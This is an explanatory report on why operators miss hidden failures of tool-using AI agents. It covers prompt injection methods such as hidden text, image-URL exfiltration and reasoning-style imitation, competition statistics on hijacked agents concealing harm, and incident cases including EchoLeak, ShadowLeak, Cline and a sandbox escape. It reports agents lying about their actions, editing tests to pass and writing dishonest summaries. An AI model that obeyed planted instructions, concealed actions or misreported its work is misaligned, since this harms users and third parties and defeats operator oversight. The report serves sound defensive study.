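# How Operators Detect and Account for Hidden Failures of Tool-Using AI Agents

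## What makes an agent's failure invisible to the people running it?

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by making tool calls, which are requests to outside software to do things like send an email, read a file or pay a bill. Companies use agents to write software, sort mail, answer customers and process paperwork. Because tool calls can have real effects, an agent can do harm and still return an answer that reads well. A hidden failure is a harmful or unauthorised action that the organisation running the agent does not notice from what it normally sees.

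In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler runs an AI agent that handles its invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, checks each invoice against the purchase order, updates supplier records and schedules payments. At noon it sends the accounts clerk a short summary. The wholesaler is the operator, the organisation that deploys and runs the agent (the "deployer" in EU law). The clerk is the user, who gives the agent its task and reads its answer.

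### The agent loop

The model reaches the mailbox or the bank only through the harness, the ordinary code around it. Bolin (2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which goes to the user.

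At the wholesaler, the model might first request the unread mail. The harness fetches nineteen messages and adds them to the prompt. The model then requests the purchase order for the first invoice, then a payment, and moves on to the next invoice after receiving the confirmation.

Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, but models accept only a limited amount of text at once. Past a certain length, Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a condensed version, part of which only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Late in a long run, the model may be working from something quite different from the original text.

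An agent's final message is model output, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the tool calls that came before. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace, the full record of a run with its messages, tool calls and results, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

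### Instructions hidden in data

Some of the text in the prompt comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it to make the agent serve them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and an agent that follows the planted instructions is a hijacked agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who adds invisible text to a CV, with an instruction for the recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. In the wholesaler's case, someone could email a PDF invoice containing white-on-white text, with instructions for the assistant to replace another supplier's bank details and leave the change out of the summary.

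Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Parameterised queries block the attack by keeping the input separate from the command, so the database engine never executes the input. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far and doesn't inherently separate data from instructions. The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers.

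Model providers try to separate the parts of a prompt by labelling each with a role, such as system, user or tool, and training the model to give some roles priority over others. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out that models are only trained to follow this ranking, and their architecture doesn't guarantee that they will. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters and written warnings are good practice but create no hard boundary.

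In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason in models' internal activations. They trained simple classifiers to identify from those activations which role label enclosed a passage, using identical text under every label so that only the label differed. When they ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening, style outweighed the labels. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user's label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of style with role was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

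Hidden instructions often fail to take over an agent. In one of the same paper's tests, plain fake commands on a web page worked at most 2% of the time against every model but one, where they worked 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist these commands mainly because they resemble attacks seen in training, in which case attacks with unfamiliar wording could still work. Operators therefore have to expect some injections to succeed.

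### Why a completed task proves little

A hijacked agent can still do its assigned job. The wholesaler's assistant can change the bank details, process the other eighteen invoices correctly, and send its summary on time. It would pass a check that the invoices were dealt with, because such a check covers only what the user asked about and leaves out everything else the agent may have changed. Routine performance figures are not much better, since one extra call among hundreds barely changes the running cost, response time or error rate.

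The extra action can also look like part of the agent's work. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in attacking agents and chose harmful actions close to the agent's assigned task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it off the list, and the user receives an ordinary-looking summary. Marking mail as read is routine for an email assistant, just as updating bank details is for the wholesaler's agent.

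Even with no attacker involved, a code change can alter documented behaviour while the program's existing tests still pass. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 small changes that do this. One replaces an exact-match rule for scoring answers with a looser check for similar meaning, which changes what the score measures. The researchers wrote these changes deliberately, so the set doesn't show how often agents make them.

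### Who sees what

At least three parties besides the clerk and the wholesaler are involved in the run: the model provider, which supplies and often hosts the model; the tool vendor, here a payment service; and the attacker who sent the invoice.

| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | The final answer, and often a tool history too long to check | The planted text, the model's full reasoning |
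| Operator (the wholesaler) | Whatever its harness records of prompts, tool calls, results and answers | The raw reasoning of a hosted model, events inside the vendor's systems |
| Model provider | Prompts and model outputs, including raw reasoning, for as long as it keeps them | Effects in outside systems that never come back as a tool result |
| Tool vendor (the payment service) | Calls to its own service and their effects there | The user's task, the text that led to the call |
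| Attacker (the sender of the invoice) | The planted text, any money or data that arrives | Most of the conversation, the agent's full set of tools |

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. That text could show that an injection is influencing the model, but operators may not be able to read all of it. OpenAI exposes only a summary of this reasoning, according to the company's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how two providers also send the customer's software an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, which the customer is not supposed to read.

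Limits on data retention can also hide failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. Bolin explains that for Codex customers on such terms, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. After the run, the customer therefore has an encrypted block of reasoning that it cannot read and that OpenAI no longer holds.

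*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observes that the deployer's logs better show how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs better show the effects of the tool itself. Both may look normal even when the agent has failed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists accountability among five classes of agent risk. CISA (2026), the US cyber agency, announced the document as joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. TechInformed, a trade outlet, reports that the guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario, in which a manipulated agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs may look legitimate. A payment service, for example, would receive an ordinary request from a known customer with valid credentials.

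### Five ways of staying hidden

Operators can miss a failure because the final answer omits it, it is in a log too long to read, nobody recorded it, another company holds the record, or someone has altered the record. Several of these can apply to the same incident.

Dziemian and colleagues study concealment, in which the agent's final response contains no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Concealment in this sense need not be intentional. The model may be following an injected request for silence, or the action may have no natural place in the summary. A hijacked model may also make up a plausible explanation for what it did. Another weakness, described in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), is that the system that acted may also write the account used to justify the action. At the wholesaler, the assistant redirects a supplier's payments, but the clerk reads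 that it handled nineteen invoices with no exceptions.

Most agent products let the user open a history of tool calls, but its size makes failures hard to find. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the record of one long task at more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and most of that is irrelevant to any given failure. The raw record is difficult for software to review too. When Sun and colleagues asked eight language models to pick out decisions that a user should check, the models did better in most settings if a program had first grouped the scattered evidence by activity. In the wholesaler's log, the change of bank details is call 212 of 340, between two routine updates to other suppliers.

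Sometimes there is no record of what the agent did. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that this common standard for connecting agents to tools has no audit trail by default, so operators that want records of tool use have to add them. Partial records are a subtler problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but leaves out the query and the data that came back, and reports that retries, approvals and handovers between agents are often missing. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), an execution log shows what happened, but the grounds for authorising an action are in prompts and working text that the system discards after the task. The wholesaler's log might show that the assistant updated a supplier at 9:42 but omit the new account number and the invoice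 text that led to the update.

More logging helps only to a limited extent, and it gives operators more to read. Agent logs contain information about intermediate steps that final answers lack, but *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

Some evidence exists but is held by other companies, so the operator cannot simply open it. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers may hold reasoning traces and system information that others reporting an incident lack. Even if everyone shares their records, it may not be possible to match them up. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes evidence spread over agents' local contexts, tool logs and messages, with no shared identifier for the decision they belong to. Records may also be kept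 for different lengths of time. If the unpaid supplier complains after six weeks, the payment service may still have a record of where the money went, but the model provider may have deleted its copy of the prompt two weeks earlier.

Finally, a complete record can still be wrong. Nian and colleagues find that agent systems seldom protect their records against undetected changes. An employee with database access could make such changes, and so could an attacker working through the agent. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a paper on agents that work directly on a user's files and programs, lists logging among the stages open to attack, because text that an attacker controls can distort the log and stay in storage for later sessions to reuse. If the wholesaler keeps its log in a folder that the assistant can write to, the hidden text that changed the bank details can also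 make the assistant delete the log entry that records the change.

### Monitoring, auditing and accountability

Monitoring means noticing a problem during the run. A monitor is a program or model that examines an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions and raises an alarm or blocks a step. David C advises operators to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He also advises them to investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. Auditing means reconstructing what happened after the run from the surviving evidence. Accountability means being able to establish whether the agent followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't.

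Nian and colleagues illustrate the last two with an agent that reads customer records and emails someone information they should not have received. The company must then find out what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. Responsibility may run along a chain from the user through the agent and an add-on to a tool and an outside service, so a log that records only the last link is not enough to establish it. Even effective monitoring may not answer these questions. If a filter blocks a suspicious payment but keeps no record, it prevents a loss but leaves an auditor nothing to examine.

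Researchers disagree somewhat about how far good records can take an operator. Nian and colleagues argue that accountability becomes achievable once an auditor can settle compliance and trace responsibility from the record alone, and they set formal conditions for such a record. Shi and DiFranzo argue that accountability also needs a forum that can question the responsible party, judge the answer and demand a correction. They consider a log at most evidence for that forum. Of the 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents they examined, 37 clearly showed traces for monitoring, two showed means of recovery, and one showed a way for affected people to challenge an action. The sample was not random, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the count reflects what the field writes about more than what it does.

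The invoice case supports the broader view. A perfect log would show which call moved the money and which PDF led to it, but not whether the wholesaler, the model provider or the payment service should bear the loss. It would also do little for the unpaid supplier, who cannot see it. The supplier needs to know that its bank details were changed, who authorised the change, and whom to ask to reverse it.

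## How often do hijacked agents hide what they did?

Most security tests of agents count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the injected instruction. They don't measure what the agent then tells the user, which determines whether anyone at the wholesaler would suspect a problem. In March 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, published the results of a public competition it ran that scored both.

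### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped with the methods of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2% of attempts), including at least once against every model. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

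In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as a mailbox or home controls. In 15 it worked on a code repository, and in eight it operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's harmless request, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action to aim for. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it for judging. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts, including unsubmitted ones. It excludes four pilot scenarios.

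Most scenarios used two judges to decide whether an attack had worked. One was a program that compared the agent's actions with the target action, including the arguments of the tool call. The other was a language model that read the agent's visible response and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Concealment was always one of them, and some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. An attack passed only if it cleared a threshold of 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

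In the email scenario from the previous section, a planted marketing email makes the assistant bury a message about a contract deadline. The participant writes the marketing email after reading the conversation so far, and knows exactly which tool call to aim for. The first judge looks for the call that marks the deadline message as read, and the second checks that the summary doesn't reveal the attack. The emails in the summary may all be real, so a user who checked them would find nothing wrong, and the deadline message in the inbox would look as if the user had already dealt with it.

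In that case the agent only had to stay silent, but other scenarios involved false statements. In one, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and a planted notice told it to post a one-star review and tell the user it had posted five stars. In another run, a coding agent edited a test so that it would always pass and said the edit improved stability.

The first judge also keeps harmless runs out of the count. One agent bought the single pack of coffee that its user wanted and ignored a planted note urging it to choose a three-pack. Its answer contained nothing suspicious, so it passed the second judge, but the first judge excluded the run because the attack had failed.

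### Separating the harm from the hiding

The overall success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and then hid it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Dziemian and colleagues give a pass rate of about 16% for the first judge and about 53% for both judges together. The 53% must be the share of harmful runs that also passed the second judge, since an agent can't pass both judges more often than it passes the first. This reading matches the model's overall rate of 8.5%, which is 53% of 16%.

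| Model | Attempts in which the agent did the harm | Share of those in which it also hid it | Attempts with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the harm rates for the three Claude models. These rates fit the 1% to 3% range the paper gives for its more robust models, which hid 24% to 46% of their harmful actions.

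Opus 4.5 did harm about four times as often as the 0.5% figure, which counts only the runs where it also hid the harm. In the other three quarters of its harmful runs, the response failed the second judge, and an attentive user might have noticed something. From Haiku to Opus, the harm rate fell by about a third, and the share of harmful runs that were hidden fell by more than two fifths. The improvement therefore seems to come more from less concealment than from fewer harmful actions, although Haiku ran with reasoning switched on and Opus without it.

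Models that resist attacks better don't always hide their harmful actions less often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust overall than the older Nova 1 Premier, but it hid 37.8% of its harmful actions, compared with 33.2% for the older model.

These shares are rough. Where a scenario required a false explanation, an agent that took the harmful action and didn't mention it could fail the second judge even though its user would have noticed nothing, which lowers the measured share. Participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it and had little reason to submit a run in which the agent revealed the attack, which may raise the share. They were also competing for prizes that required concealment, whereas a thief who needs only one payment to go through may not care whether the agent's summary mentions it.

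### How far the competition's figures carry

The rules favoured the attackers. Participants knew the target action, could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and could see which tools the agent had used. The fraudster who emails the wholesaler an invoice would have to guess most of this. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the protective filters that some of them run by default. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

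In other respects the set-up made attacks harder, or at least differed from normal use. The agent had a single turn, possibly with several rounds of tool calls, so attackers could not build up an attack over a longer exchange. Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning switched off. That may matter, because when the researchers later replayed a set of successful attacks on the model Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without it. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would catch attacks that the final answer conceals.

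Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of the activity, and participants could reuse a successful approach on other models. Still, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate was not clearly related to the number of attackers. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that even 0.5% is serious, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the 0.5% applies only to attacks, while most of an agent's inputs are ordinary. But successes kept rising almost linearly with the number of attempts, so a persistent attacker should expect to succeed eventually.

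The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely more on a passage's style than on its label. In about 119,000 attempts, participants told the agent to act silently, but only 3.0% of these succeeded, slightly less than the average. Most attempts combined several strategies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one.

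Some attacks worked widely with small changes. One family, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A robust model therefore protects an operator from many low-effort attacks, but an attack that does work on it will probably work on its competitors too.

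### When the user's task succeeds as well

An attack can also escape notice because the user gets what they asked for. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks on shopping agents in a simulated online store, to measure how often this happens. They ran each attack three times on four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,168 runs. In 1,872 of these, the attacker's text was in the store's content, such as a product review. In the rest, the attacker altered the user's request directly, which requires more access than an outsider would normally have.

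For the runs with planted content, the researchers recorded separately whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task. This gives four outcomes:

| | User's task intact | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| **Attack succeeds** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

Stealthy parasitism is the case in which the run serves both the user and the attacker, as it did at the wholesaler.

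Planted attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the user's task in only about 19%. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, at least about 31% of runs must have been stealthy parasitism, in which the attack succeeds and the user's task stays intact. At least six in ten successful attacks on users would therefore pass a check that the task was complete.

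Attacks close to the user's request were harder to spot and worked more often. One test used planted text to try to make two agents buy a particular product. When that product was in the category the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on one agent and 79% on the other, and disrupted the task in 13% and 8%. When the product was from a different category, the success rate fell to about 30% on both. If the pattern holds outside shopping, an attacker who wants the wholesaler's assistant to change a supplier's record has a better chance of succeeding than one who wants it to do something unrelated to invoices.

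Sometimes the attack harms others instead of the user. Wang and colleagues note that a planted review may steer the agent to an acceptable product while harming competing sellers and the platform's rankings. The user then has no reason to complain, and the sellers never see the agent's answer.

StakeBench doesn't measure concealment in Gray Swan's sense, because an agent can finish the task and still mention the strange instruction it found. The results come from one simulated store and two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded and whether the task was disrupted.

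### Rates for current models

Gray Swan has held further competitions since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results on a benchmark from the first half of 2026, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most competitors. Anthropic has since upgraded the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

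Such figures depend heavily on the test. On an earlier version of the same benchmark, 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate for the same model more than doubled with newer attacks and scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is an even clearer example. On that earlier benchmark, the Sol version failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time and the Luna version 43.9%, which made Luna the weakest of the three. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests with planted content, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the strongest by that measure, so an operator choosing between the two would pick a different model depending on the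 test.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they keep trying. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The chance that at least one attack had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Adaptive attacks succeed much more often than a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also tested its models with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Without extra safeguards, 57% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5 with reasoning on. Classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut these rates to 13% and 18%. Anthropic uses this set-up as a stress test and considers it far more favorable to the attacker than real conditions.

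In that test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through requests handled by an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier flags it as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, which happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An operator may therefore select one model and read its published injection rate, but have a different model handle the step at which the hijacking happens.

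Agents that browse the web resisted attacks better. With Anthropic's full safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the same result for Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

All of these results give one success rate per model and test, with no separate figure for concealment. Estimates of the share of harmful actions that an agent hides therefore have to rely on the figures for the 2025 models.

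### Asking the agent what it did

Asking the agent about a suspicious run may not reveal what it hid. If the operator asks in the same session, the harness normally sends the model the earlier conversation, including the planted text, so an instruction to keep quiet can affect the answer just as it affected the summary. In a new session, the model has no memory of the run and can only use whatever records the harness supplies, which the operator could read directly.

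A clean answer is only weak evidence that an agent did no harm. In the competition, about 16 of every 100 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro led the agent to do harm, and in eight or nine of those 16 it also hid what it did. If all 84 harmless runs also ended in a clean answer, seeing one would lower the probability of harm only from 16% to about 9%. If the agent openly reported some of the attacks it resisted, fewer harmless runs would end in a clean answer, and the probability would stay above 9%. An answer that mentions a strange instruction is more useful than a clean one because it gives the operator something to investigate.

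Some agents disclose the harmful action but give a false reason for it. Reco, a software vendor, planted a fake routing note in a customer record, with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. It then had an agent running on Claude Fable 5 work with that record. The agent looked up the deals and told the user it was checking whether the company was already in the pipeline, so that the user wouldn't "step on an existing deal". A user would probably read this as diligence. They couldn't tell from the explanation or the query that a stranger's note prompted the search.

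Models can also misreport their work when nobody is attacking them. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that in a test of how models describe their own coding work, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But when standing instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's finding concerns genuine standing instructions, but attackers often disguise planted text as standing instructions, so the same weakness could affect what a hijacked agent tells its user.

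The clerk at the wholesaler might ask the assistant whether it changed any bank details that morning. If it answers no, the clerk still has to compare the account numbers in the supplier database with yesterday's.

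## What did operators see in the cases that became known?

Most published cases are demonstrations in which researchers attacked a real product and no customer is known to have lost anything. A few are attacks by strangers on agents in everyday use. The demonstrations are easier to follow because the researchers know what text they planted and when the agent read it. After a real attack, somebody has to work that out from whatever records are left.

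### Leaks with no trace on the customer's network

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim Labs, a security company's research team, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.

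The employee saw an answer and perhaps a broken image. The planted text included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer contained no sign of it. The image request went through a Microsoft Teams service that companies trust, so it could pass their outbound filters, according to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025).

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the flaw on 11 June, about five months after the report. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes the company's assurance that nobody had exploited it. A CISA entry from the same week, in the vulnerability database run by GCVE (2025), also lists exploitation as "none". Customers would have struggled to confirm this themselves, because they would have had to find one harmless-looking email and the later answer that it had influenced.

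Customers could see even less of ShadowLeak. The security company Radware found this flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and connected accounts and writes up the results. Radware reported it to OpenAI in June 2025. The attacker again sends an email, this time with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the agent adds names and other details from the mailbox to the attacker's web address and opens it. Radware found that a plain instruction worked about half the time, and that urgent wording and an address resembling a compliance check made the attack succeed more often.

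In EchoLeak, the employee's own software sent the data out, but in ShadowLeak the agent sent it from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's firewall and network logs contained no evidence of the leak. The attacker's email was still in the mailbox, but only OpenAI could have had a record of the web request. A company can log each tool call if it runs its own harness, but not if it uses an agent hosted by the model provider. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Radware, which sells protection for agents, described the leak as nearly impossible to detect, but this is true for the customer, not for OpenAI. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* covers other flaws that Radware found in ChatGPT.

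### File reads missing from the audit log

When Copilot opens a file for someone, Microsoft's audit log should record it. On 4 July 2025 an employee of Pistachio, a security training company, was trying to generate log entries to test a product when he noticed that some were missing. Copilot had read and summarised a file, but the log had no entry for it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he found that a user could cause the gap on purpose and that it also happened by chance.

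The user got a correct summary, but the administrator's log looked as if nobody had opened the file. An empty log is evidence that nobody read a file only if every way of reading it creates an entry. Here, the entry depended partly on how the conversation with Copilot went. An employee could have copied many documents before resigning, and an investigator who trusted the log would have cleared them. The person who found the flaw couldn't provide a screenshot of a case where the entry was missing by accident, because Copilot had shortened its chat history.

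Microsoft completed its fix on 17 August, six weeks after the report. But Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so customers' logs may have had gaps for at least that long.

According to the finder, who is the only source for this exchange, Microsoft said on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a software vulnerability, because it would install the fix itself and customers didn't need to do anything. That policy is reasonable for patches, but the fix could not restore the missing log entries. A hospital that relies on the log to show who opened patient files needs to know which period it can't trust.

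### The attack on Cline

The best-documented attack with real victims hit Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that instructions in a report's title could take over the agent. The agent's workspace shared stored files with the system that published new versions, so an attacker who took over the agent could then get the publishing credentials.

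Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. According to *Clinejection* (2026), he tried three more times to reach the company by email and direct message but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had already used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to a report whose title contained instructions, filed by an unknown account on 28 January. The account closed the report about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The report is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from an independent archive of the site's public activity. The wholesaler's mailbox has no such archive, so an email deleted there might be impossible to recover.

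Khan also noticed unusual failures in the publishing system's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, but he couldn't tell whether an attacker had got in through the bug-report agent. Cline's post-mortem describes the injection as something an attacker could do and doesn't mention the January report.

Cline then deleted the wrong access token for npm, a site that distributes software packages, while replacing its credentials, and left the exposed one active. The management page it checked showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was correct, but it could only show that nobody had used the stolen token yet.

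On 17 February someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no sign of stolen user data. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point.

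### Other cases from 2026

In May 2026 an attacker stole cryptocurrency through two agents on the social network X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and the chatbot Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, an agent that could move funds. Bankrbot then made the transfer. As with the bug report at Cline, the effects of the attack outlasted the text that caused it. The theft was easy to see, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the original message was no longer available for review.

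Sometimes the planted text comes from a supplier. In early December 2026, a developer noticed that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions to his AI agent instead of normal results. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the agent was told to provide the computer's login name, the address of the code repository, and its own task, instructions and tools. The developer did not send this information. He repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the replies carried a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

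Alibaba said the prompts were a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. It hasn't disclosed whether any agent complied. Other customers who kept the full text of tool results could search their logs for the prompts, but only Alibaba knows what data it received.

In one case that involved no injection, an AI agent escaped from a researcher's security tests and retrieved customer records from WorkOS, which sells tools to software developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent began retrieving records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. The copying might have gone on for longer if it had been slower. WorkOS learned that the intruder was an AI agent after the researcher came forward.

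The attacks that researchers published in July 2026 were all demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security got Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read a user's email, documents and calendar. Another browser extension fakes a click on one of Claude's built-in tasks, and Claude treats the click as the user's. If the user has allowed Claude to act without asking, the task runs silently. An investigator relying on a log that recorded the click as genuine would wrongly attribute it to the user. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) reports that the vulnerable code did not change in eight updates. The flaw was still there on 7 July, nearly seven weeks after the date that Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) gives for Manifold's report.

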